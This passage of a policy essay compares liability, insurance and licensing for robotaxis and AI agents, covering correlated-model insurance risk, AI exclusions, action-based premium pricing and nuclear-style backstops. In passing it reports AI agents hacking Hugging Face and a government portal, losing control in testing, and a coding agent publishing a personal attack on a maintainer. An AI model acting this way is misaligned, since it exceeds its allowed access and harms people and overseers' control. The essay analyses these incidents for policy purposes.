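| Little scope for carelessness | Yes, if the insurer sees the fleet's data | Depends on whether the insurer can see how customers use the agent |

The fleet's weak point is its shared software, because a bad update could cause the same mistake in several cities. But each car can only hit what is near it, and the operator can take the fleet off the road after the first few crashes. A bad update to an AI model could corrupt the records of thousands of companies before anyone noticed.

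Carelessness is also harder to control with agents. A company might insure an agent that asks for approval before every payment, then turn off that requirement because it slows the work down.

*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that an insurance industry body found that generative AI violates three of Berliner's nine criteria for insurability and strains five more. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang et al., 2026) scores particular failures rather than generative AI as a whole, and concludes that some of them, such as false statements by a model, meet every criterion. Both assessments can be right, because an insurer can estimate how often one airline's chatbot will misquote a fare but would struggle to cover every chatbot on the same model going wrong at once.

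### A thousand risks and one shared failure

Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1 percent chance every year of losing $1 million through an agent's mistake. An insurer that covers them all expects to pay $10 million a year. If the mistakes are independent, claims will exceed $20 million in fewer than one year in 500, so an insurer that holds $10 million beyond its expected claims can nearly always pay.

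Now suppose the only danger is a flaw in a model that all 1,000 companies use. Each company still has a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million, and the insurer still expects to pay $10 million a year on average. But in 99 years out of 100 it pays nothing, and in the other it owes $1 billion. If investors want 8 percent a year for keeping money in reserve, the premiums are very different:

| | Independent failures | One shared failure |
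|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Standard deviation of yearly claims | $3.1 million | $99.5 million |
| Extra reserve | $10 million | $990 million |
| Premium per customer | $10,800 | $89,200 |

Few companies would pay $89,200 a year to insure an expected loss of $10,000.

Most real portfolios would contain both independent and shared risks. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) show in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* that as an insurer adds customers, the variance of its average claim approaches q(1 − q)(S − I)², where q is the chance of a shared failure, S is the average loss per customer when it happens, and I is the average loss per customer otherwise. If q is 1 in 1,000, S is $1 million and I is $9,000, the standard deviation never falls below about $31,000 per customer, about three times the expected loss, however many customers the insurer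 signs up. With fully independent risks, 100,000 customers would bring it down to about $315.

Customers can reduce the problem by using different models. If half of the 1,000 companies switched to an unrelated one, each model's failure would cost $500 million instead of $1 billion, though either model could fail. Leung and colleagues point out that companies can do this without waiting for a new kind of insurance. They examined 26 insurance products and exclusions and found none that publicly offers to cover the combined losses from one model provider's failure.

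### Who is excluding AI

Since January 1, 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from Verisk, an insurance data company, to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three versions. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel. The second excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third excludes injury and damage from a company's products or completed work.

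More than 60 insurance groups, including Chubb, Travelers and AIG, have filed to exclude AI from coverage, according to CSIS, and state regulators reportedly approved over 80 percent of such requests. W. R. Berkley wrote a much wider exclusion for "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose coverage merely because a plaintiff mentioned AI. Verisk confirmed in July that it was drafting exclusions specifically for agents.

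But an insurer that files an exclusion may not use it, and AIG has said it has no current plans to. Cyber insurers are responding differently to AI from general liability insurers. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) found in August that most of the changes cyber insurers were making clarified how existing policies apply to AI. Some were discussing exclusions for cases where one model's failure affects many organizations.

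Unclear wording may be a bigger problem for customers than outright exclusion. Suppose a company lets an agent into its network to fix security flaws, and the agent exploits one of them and exposes customer data. The company gave the agent access, so the insurer could argue that the access was authorized and the incident was therefore not a covered attack.

Some of the most alarming claims about AI coverage come from people selling a remedy. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports a claim by Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to supply insurers with pricing evidence, that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes) cites a study by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures agents. The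 study estimates that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to agents may be in conventional policies that weren't designed for them. By contrast, the insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May that worries about insurability would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, since existing policies already pay some AI claims.

### Who is selling cover

CSIS puts the largest specialist AI policies at $25 million to $50 million per customer. These are some of the main products:

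| Seller | What it covers | Limit or condition |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC | Agent errors, including false output and leaked data | Up to $50 million; the agent must pass AIUC's certification, with outside tests every quarter |
| Armilla | False output, poor performance and regulatory violations | Up to $25 million |
| Munich Re | A model performing below an agreed standard | Insurer and customer must agree on the measure in advance |
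| AXA XL | Poisoned training data and some legal violations | Only for companies developing or deploying their own generative models |

AXA XL's condition leaves out companies that only use a service such as ChatGPT, which is how most small businesses use AI. A newer company, Harbor, plans to monitor all of a customer's agents, block bad actions before they happen and cover the remaining risk. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor has raised $10 million. Without a larger insurer behind it, that money would pay for at most ten losses of $1 million.

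Cover of $50 million is ten times what California requires of a robotaxi company, and would easily pay for the $9,000 ticket to Lisbon or the investigation of the Medicare breach, but it is small compared with the claims developers face. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in 2025, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up their own insurance subsidiaries, which would organize their reserves but wouldn't by themselves add outside money.

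The insurance on sale also does not match the failures people report. A companion study to Leung and colleagues' paper examined 3,054 public AI incidents. Seven insurance products covered "model drift", the gradual decline of a model's accuracy, but the study found no recorded incident of it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most common recent problem. Drift may go unreported, but insurers also seem to favor failures they can define and measure.

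### Pricing an agent by what it does

Xu and colleagues propose measuring an agent's risk by the task, using the customer it was done for and the record of every action the agent took. The same deletion might cause no loss in a test folder and a large loss in a bank's payment system, so one price per model would overcharge cautious customers and undercharge risky ones. The cautious customers would then leave, and the insurer would have to raise the price.

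Fixed rules score each action, mainly by whether anyone could undo it. Reading a file scores zero. Other actions score higher if they affect more records, involve more uncertainty, come at a riskier stage of the task or leave clear evidence that the agent caused the loss. The method combines the average score with the average of the riskiest fifth of actions, so that many harmless actions don't mask a dangerous one. It converts the result into a chance of failure and multiplies that by the customer's potential loss, after applying any deductible and policy limit.

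In one worked example, an agent repairs some code that handles dates and then changes a company's live database. Eight of its ten actions only read, test or check, and score zero for risk. The code edit scores 0.08 and the database change 0.62, which gives a 22 percent chance of failure. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453, and the premium, including an allowance for unusually bad outcomes, is $12,324. Hardly anyone would pay that for one task. Having a person check the database change first would be far cheaper, and would also be the recommended step under the method.

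Xu and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 simulated tasks and on records of 1,000 tasks by real coding agents. In the simulation, it cut the average pricing error from $17,700 under a single price to $569. That result is partly due to the simulation's design, which generated each record from the same failure probability the method was trying to estimate.

On the real records, accurate premiums alone prevented no losses. Using the scores to decide when to review or restrict the agent cut the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases by 72 percent, to about $3,100, and required intervening in 19 percent of tasks. Intervening whenever an agent used a dangerous kind of tool affected 26 percent of tasks and left that average at about $5,000.

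All the dollar losses are assumptions based on public incidents, since no insurer has published a record of agent claims. An expert accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which confirms that the labels were reasonable but not that a deletion would cost the stated amount. The danger signal is also fairly weak. In a separate test on 5,000 real coding records, the score ranked a bad run above a good one about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

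Xu and colleagues conclude that insurers can price coverage for an agent only if it has a defined role, fixed permissions and a history of similar tasks. The role limits what the agent does, roughly as the operational design domain limits where and in what conditions a robotaxi drives. An insurer could learn to price coverage for an agent that pays supplier invoices of up to $5,000, but an agent told to "run my business" would have no history of similar tasks on which to base a price.

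### Would insurers make agents safer?

An insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to prevent them. American fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and state and local governments turned many of its model codes into law. Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that insurance could do for AI what it did for fire safety in Benjamin Franklin's Philadelphia. Dattani and Kvist co-founded AIUC, and Trout advises it. AIUC's certification is a small example, because a company must get its agent tested before it can buy the insurance.

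Cyber insurance is a more recent precedent, and it is discouraging. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that it did little in more than two decades to reduce customers' exposure to attacks. Companies seldom had to report incidents, so insurers lacked data and were unprepared for a surge of ransomware in 2019 and 2020. Insurers judged customers by questionnaires that missed important details, and closer inspection risked driving customers to a competitor. Most premiums depended on revenue or industry, so improving security often did not lower a company's premium.

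Insurers didn't reliably learn from their own claims either. The lawyers they supplied after an attack sometimes discouraged investigators from recording which safeguards had been in place, because a plaintiff might use the information. Schwarcz and Wolff expect that AI insurers, too, will help customers limit their liability without making their systems safer. They make an exception for driverless cars, whose crashes are visible and easier to model.

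Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous cyber insurers with making multi-factor authentication, such as a code sent to a phone, standard in industry. This is compatible with the critics' account, because insurers can spread a simple precaution that already exists but are less likely to discover a new one. Insurers of AI agents could already require spending limits and backups, but nobody yet knows which tests best predict whether an agent will misbehave.

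One advantage agents have over company networks is that they can log every action. An insurer with access to the logs wouldn't have to rely on a questionnaire. But customers may refuse to hand over logs that contain confidential information, and competition could again favor the insurer that asks for less. Schwarcz and Wolff would therefore start by requiring companies to report incidents.

Insurance also depends on liability. The Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) warned a California policy group that insurance alone would not make AI companies pay for the harm they cause. If the economic loss rule defeats the victims' claims, the developer has no liability to insure, and insurers have no reason to demand a safer model. Many of the new policies cover businesses that use agents, and those businesses can restrict what an agent does but can't fix the underlying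 model.

### Compulsory cover and the nuclear precedent

Weil and colleagues recommend compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI. Companies selling agents could easily meet a $5 million requirement on today's market, and it would ensure that ordinary victims got paid. A $10 billion requirement would work more like a ban, because no insurer offers that much coverage. Only companies rich enough to self-insure could keep selling agents, if the law allowed it.

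The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed compulsory insurance for AI, modeled on the US system for nuclear power. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because private insurers would not cover the worst reactor accidents. Today the operator of a large reactor must buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the large reactors pay up to about $158 million per reactor. With roughly 95 reactors, the insurance and these payments total around $16 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress has promised to decide what further compensation is necessary.

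Operators pay into the second layer only after an accident, so nobody has to keep $15 billion idle. This arrangement would help with the case of 1,000 agents that can all fail together, where most of the premium paid for a reserve that the insurer almost never used. It also gives operators a reason to watch one another. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect each other's plants.

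The cap, however, weakens the incentive to prevent the largest accidents. If a meltdown caused $50 billion of harm, the operator's own assessment of $158 million for that reactor would cover about 0.3 percent of it. A precaution that limited the harm to $20 billion would save the operator nothing in damages, because both amounts exceed the cap. Judgment-proof defendants have the same weak incentive, but here a statute created it. Nuclear operators still have strong reasons to take care, since an accident could destroy a plant worth billions and a federal agency can shut them down.

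The AIUC coalition, which wrote *Underwriting the Agent Economy* and includes researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, has sketched an AI version. As CSIS describes it, private insurance would cover roughly the first $500 million of losses, an industry pool in the low tens of billions would come next, and the government would cover losses beyond both. A $20 billion pool could pay for the $1 billion failure in the earlier example, but it would cover only 2 percent of a $1 trillion disaster.

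The pool would also have few members. If five developers shared it, each might owe $4 billion, and they would have to pay just when a disaster had reduced the value of the whole industry. Deciding which losses count would be harder than for nuclear accidents, because reactors are at known sites, while a faulty model could cause losses in thousands of businesses at once. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drugmaker Merck and its insurers spent years arguing over whether a war exclusion applied to a claim of about $1.4 billion. CSIS therefore wants Congress to define the qualifying event in advance.

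Britain also backed terrorism insurance after bombings in London in the early 1990s, and the United States did so after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The AIUC coalition warns that the American program works as a subsidy and encourages carelessness. An AI backstop would do the same if developers got it for free.

The government could instead charge each developer an annual fee for the risk that the government takes over. For the $10 billion company that risks a $1 trillion disaster, the fee would be $990 million. Halving the risk would halve the fee, so the company would buy the $100 million safeguard. The government would need the same uncertain estimate that Weil asks a jury to make, but it could revise the fee every year as evidence came in.

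## Where does the comparison between driverless cars and AI agents fail?

An insurer can price coverage for a robotaxi fleet partly because crashes are hard to miss, one company controls the cars, and the cars stay within a known area. AI agents often lack all three features, and different parts of the vehicle rules depend on each one. Some of what is missing has workable substitutes. The hardest things to replace are control over a system once anyone can download the software, and the state's power to take a dangerous system out of use.

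### Harm that nobody notices

The cyclist with the broken collarbone knows that a car hit her, when it happened and which company's name was on its door. Injury claims, insurance statistics and federal crash reports all begin with someone noticing a crash.

An agent's mistakes may go unnoticed. Suppose an employer's agent screens 10,000 job applications and wrongly rejects 300 qualified people. They get the same email as every other unsuccessful applicant, so they have no reason to suspect a mistake. Interface adds that some harms, such as misinformation, become visible only at a large scale. No individual could prove that they suffered a share of such harm.

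*Mobley v. Workday* shows how little evidence a victim may have. Derek Mobley said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform and got none. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no human had read his application. In 2024 a federal judge let him argue that, in law, Workday had acted on the employers' behalf (cited in Blycha, Myint and colleagues, *Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). Mobley was suing under discrimination law. A negligence claim would probably have failed because his loss was only financial.

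Someone who notices the harm may still not know whose agent caused it. An agent identifier could work like a license plate. Today's technical protocols can show that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but Blycha and colleagues point out that they can't establish who is legally responsible for it. They propose a registry that would tie each agent to an identified person or company, and they want organizations to admit only registered agents. Criminals wouldn't register their agents, and employees might not either, since Blycha and colleagues believe that people in most organizations already use agents without approval.

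In Britain, insurers fund the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates victims of uninsured and hit-and-run drivers. AI developers could pay into a similar fund for people who can prove that an agent harmed them but not whose agent it was. The fund would not help the 300 applicants, who don't know they have a claim.

Logs are more useful for tracing a harm than for noticing it. Yao treats the log of the exchange between user and agent as the main evidence, because a court can search it for the point where the agent departed from the task the user had authorized. But the defendant usually holds that log, and often only the defendant knows that anything went wrong.

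This makes compulsory incident reporting more important for agents than for cars. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over a July incident in which the company's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI says that it published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organizations affected. California is asking for $2,500 per violation. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the penalty would be $200,000, less than a tenth of what Cruise paid in fines, though the court could count many more. If companies had to report each incident within days, the state could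 get the facts without suing.

### No careful driver to compare with

A robotaxi's operational design domain specifies where and when the car will drive, and California's permits depend on it. Human drivers provide a benchmark for how well the car should drive there, which Britain's "careful and competent" standard relies on. But a general-purpose agent might prepare a tax return and then negotiate a lease, so no single error rate describes its performance.

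Professional standards could fill part of this gap. A court could hold an AI agent that prepares taxes to the standard of a competent accountant, and Yao would borrow from malpractice law when a person relies on an agent's apparent expertise. One of Yao's examples, *Mata v. Avianca*, shows a limit of this approach. In 2023, two lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and the judge fined them and their firm $5,000. The fine was fair because lawyers can check whether a case exists. A tenant who uses an agent to fight an eviction is less able to check its work, so holding the agent's provider to a professional standard would matter more.

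Comparing error rates can also mislead. Suppose human bookkeepers make three mistakes in every 1,000 payments and each mistake costs $500, for a total of $1,500. An agent makes only one mistake in every 1,000 payments, but one in 20 of its mistakes sends $100,000 to the wrong account, while the rest cost $500 each. Its average mistake costs $5,475, so it loses more than three times as much money as the bookkeepers while making a third as many mistakes. The $100,000 mistake happens only once in 20,000 payments, so a short trial would probably miss it. Comparisons of robotaxis with human drivers have the same problem because deaths are rare, but regulators at least know that deaths are the rare event to count.

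Some tasks given to AI agents have no professional equivalent. In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. The agent's operator had let it find bugs, submit fixes and write a blog, and reportedly hadn't read the post before it was published. No profession combines those jobs, but a court could still conclude that a reasonable person would not have published the attack.

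For harder cases, Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard. Besides asking for confirmation and keeping logs, an agent would have to check the limits on its task and show how reliable its information is. A court could test for these features without comparing the agent to a person. But an agent could have all of them and still do the job worse than a person, so the standard can't show whether using the agent was a good idea.

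A deployer can create a more direct substitute for the operational design domain by giving the agent a narrow role, which insurers already prefer. The customer then loses some of the flexibility that made a general-purpose agent attractive.

### One model, many hands

Waymo controls its driving software and the cars that use it, so an injured person knows whom to sue and a recall can reach every car. An AI agent's behavior depends on a model, the deployer's software, outside tools and the user's instructions, and a different party may be responsible for each.

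Instructions to an AI agent can be more ambiguous than instructions to a robotaxi. A passenger gives an address, but a user might tell an agent to "clean up my inbox" and lose ten years of email. Interface asks whether the user should have been clearer or the developer should have made the agent better at handling ambiguity. Companies sell agents on the promise that ordinary language is enough, so the developer should usually bear the loss if the agent deleted the messages without asking.

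An agent can also pass part of a job to another company's agent, which adds possible defendants. Interface warns that deployers often bear too much of the legal burden because they have little power to negotiate with developers. Naming one responsible company, as Britain does for vehicles, would still help the victim.

Recalls can work well for agents that run on the developer's own servers, because the developer can replace a faulty model for every customer without waiting for anyone to install an update.

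The comparison fails for open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone can then download, run and alter the model. It is as if Waymo let strangers copy its driving software, retrain it to ignore red lights and install it in any car. The developer can't recall the copies and may not know who has them.

The law could make whoever alters a model responsible for the harm that results. American product liability law already leans this way, since a manufacturer is generally not liable for harm from a substantial later change that it couldn't have foreseen. But people routinely strip the safeguards from open models, so a developer would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen this. Holding only the person who altered the model liable would also leave many victims with a defendant who is anonymous or can't pay. But if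 the original developer had to pay for all the harm anyone did with the weights, few companies would publish capable models, and researchers and small businesses would lose the benefits.

A reasonable compromise would make developers liable for publishing weights without first testing what the model can do once its safeguards are gone. Such a rule wouldn't reach someone who publishes weights anonymously. Europe's revised product liability directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, although a company that builds it into a commercial product can still be liable.

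### When the user is the wrongdoer

A robotaxi passenger can't order the car to run somebody down, so the vehicle rules mostly didn't need to cover passengers with criminal plans. An AI agent's user, however, may be able to order it to carry out a break-in. Smalley reports that OpenAI already faces suits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to violent crimes by its users.

American law sometimes holds people liable for helping someone else commit a wrong. Yao cites Section 876 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of court decisions. The section covers anyone who gives a wrongdoer substantial assistance. In *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), a burglar killed a doctor who surprised him, and a federal appeals court held the burglar's partner liable for the death because she had knowingly kept the books for his business in stolen goods. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme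 Court rejected claims against social media companies over an Islamic State attack. The companies had offered the group the same services as everyone else and had not consciously taken part in the attack.

A developer that sells agents to the general public looks more like Twitter than like the burglar's partner. That would change if its monitoring had flagged a customer's break-ins and the developer had left the account open. A carmaker seldom sees how a criminal uses its car, and the publisher of an open-weight model can't see what users ask for, but a developer that hosts an agent can see much of it.

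A hacked hospital could also claim that the developer was negligent because it left out safeguards that would have blocked the request. Courts are reluctant to hold a company liable for a crime someone else chose to commit, but less so when that crime was the obvious danger. A car owner who lends the keys to a visibly drunk friend can be liable on similar grounds for a crash the friend causes.

Strict liability makes less sense for users' crimes than for an agent's own mistakes. Suppose a tougher filter would prevent 15 attacks a year that each cost $400,000, for a total of $6 million. It would also refuse 90,000 legitimate requests from security staff, each worth $100 to them, for a total of $9 million. The filter would do more harm than good, but a developer that had to pay for every attack would install it anyway unless the refusals cost it more than $6 million in lost business. Under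 a negligence rule, a court could weigh the refusals against the attacks.

### Could an agent's output be protected speech?

Robotaxi companies cannot argue that the First Amendment protects how their cars drive, so regulators could order recalls and suspend permits without a dispute over free speech. AI agents produce text as well as actions, and the judge in the Character Technologies case left open whether a chatbot's output is protected speech.

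Older cases about books and charts suggest where courts might draw the line between information and products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which ones to eat. A federal appeals court held that product liability didn't apply to the ideas in the book and that the publisher had no duty to check them. The court distinguished aeronautical charts, which other decisions had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, like a compass. The court added that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might also be a product.

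An agent that identifies a mushroom from a user's photograph seems closer to the chart, though its developer would compare it to the book. The comparison with a book is weak once an agent buys a ticket or deletes a file.

The Constitution doesn't protect every statement either. The maintainer attacked by the coding agent could sue for defamation if the post contained false claims of fact. He would have to prove that somebody was at fault, which can be difficult. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had warned users about errors and the journalist hadn't believed the claim.

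The speech argument may be a stronger objection to licensing than to damages. If a model's output or its published weights count as speech, a law requiring official approval before release could be a prior restraint, which courts seldom allow. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to communicate ideas. Nobody reads model weights for ideas, so a court might not extend the ruling to them. A license that depended on whether a system can break into computer networks would be easier to defend than one that depended on the content of its output.

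### No road to close

Permits can restrict robotaxis because the cars have to use public roads. California could keep Waymo off its freeways because the state controls them, but OpenAI's agent didn't need anyone's permission before it got into Australia's Medicare portal from abroad.

A license for developers might give governments a comparable point of control. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed legislation for frontier labs, the few companies that build the most capable models. His plan, set out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calls for risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators who work inside the labs, limits on how fast AI systems can help build their successors, and measures to pace the frontier. He opposes a general pause, but *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that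 he suggested letting the government block training or releases, and making labs wait 60 to 90 days before a new model helps develop the next one.

A license that companies needed only before releasing a product would not have covered the Medicare agent, which OpenAI was using for its own research, or the models that hacked Hugging Face, which OpenAI was testing. California requires robotaxi companies to get a permit even to test on public roads, so the closest equivalent for AI would cover training and internal use.

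Licensing also requires an agency that can refuse a license. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed framework under which CAISI, the federal government's AI testing center, would evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI couldn't block a model, and a developer could release it if the evaluation missed a deadline. In California, by contrast, a robotaxi company must wait for the DMV's approval before carrying passengers, even if the DMV is slow. The institute suggests that the government could do the AI assessments itself, since there are only about five frontier labs.

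David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large labs can absorb fixed costs that startups can't. Compliance costs of $20 million a year, for example, would take 0.1 percent of revenue at a company with $20 billion in sales and half the revenue at a company with $40 million. Dickinson argues more generally that a few large companies have more to gain from shaping rules than the scattered public has from resisting them.

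People are also suspicious of the proposal because of who made it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) objected that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) found that the November plan was received coolly outside Anthropic, though OpenAI's leaders published their own call for limits on the same day.

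Sacks's objection is strongest against a license that also covers the small custom models businesses build for themselves. It is weaker if the rules apply only to companies that can train a frontier model, since a company with $40 million in sales is unlikely to be one of them. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about small models because people can download them and remove most of their guardrails. A license narrow enough to spare startups would not address that problem.

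A license would do more to entrench the large labs if it also protected them from lawsuits. Amodei argues that complying with AI legislation should not shield a company from liability, and that liability should depend on fault (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). His position would roughly preserve current law, and it stops well short of the strict liability that Weil wants.

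The comparison is weakest when the company is foreign. A foreign robotaxi has to be physically in the United States to injure anyone there, but a foreign AI model can be downloaded. The United States could stop an unlicensed foreign company from selling agents to American customers, but it would struggle to keep people from downloading a model the company had published. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, raises a similar problem, doubting that a domestic slowdown can make the risks of superintelligent AI very small because America's lead over China is too short.

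### Lawsuits that outlast the technology

According to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025), the jury in the Key Largo case returned its verdict on August 1, 2025, more than six years after the crash. The family waited almost two years to sue, so the lawsuit itself took a little over four years.

AI changes faster than courts decide liability cases. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years, models went from barely producing one coherent line of code to writing most of the software at the leading AI companies. At the pace of the Tesla case, a jury would decide in 2033 whether an agent that caused harm in December 2026 was reasonably designed. By then, its developer would probably have stopped offering it.

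Delay also weakens the threat of damages. If a startup expects to earn 15 percent a year on its money, a $10 million judgment six years away is equivalent to paying about $4.3 million today, unless the court adds interest. The startup may also have closed by then.

Regulators acted much faster in the vehicle cases:

| Event | Response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo cars enter a freeway closure, 2026 | California bars Waymo from freeways | 6 days |
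| Cruise robotaxi drags a pedestrian, 2023 | California suspends Cruise's driverless permits | 22 days |
| OpenAI agents hack Hugging Face, 2026 | California files a lawsuit | About 4 months |
| Tesla crash in Key Largo, 2019 | Jury reaches a verdict | More than 6 years |

The OpenAI figure covers only the time it took to file the suit. California had no permit to suspend, so it had to go to court.

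New legislation is slow too, as Congress's nine years of work on driverless cars shows. Dickinson's warning that such laws become outdated is a good argument for negligence law as a body of rules. But a regulator who has to stop a faulty agent this week needs a power more like the DMV's.

### Problems that cars had too

Several of these gaps once looked serious for cars. Even the record of a crash wasn't always easy to get. In the Key Largo case, a self-described hacker working for the plaintiffs had to recover the missing data from a chip in the car, according to Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*.

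Driverless cars once posed similar problems to AI agents. Nobody could say whether they were safer than human drivers until companies had driven millions of miles, and lawyers expected the developer, the carmaker and the fleet's owner to blame one another. German law then required automated vehicles to record who was in control, NHTSA required crash reports, and Waymo made itself the legal operator of its cars. These steps created features that people now describe as natural to vehicles. Governments and companies could take similar steps for agents by requiring logs, collecting incident reports and naming one responsible company.

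The reply is much less convincing for open weights and for crimes by users. Car owners have always been able to tamper with their own vehicles, but they couldn't distribute working copies widely, as someone who modifies an open-weight model can. Regulators also had more time with cars. NHTSA didn't order companies to report automated-driving crashes until 2021, three years after the death in Tempe, but robotaxi fleets were still small enough then that the delay did limited damage.
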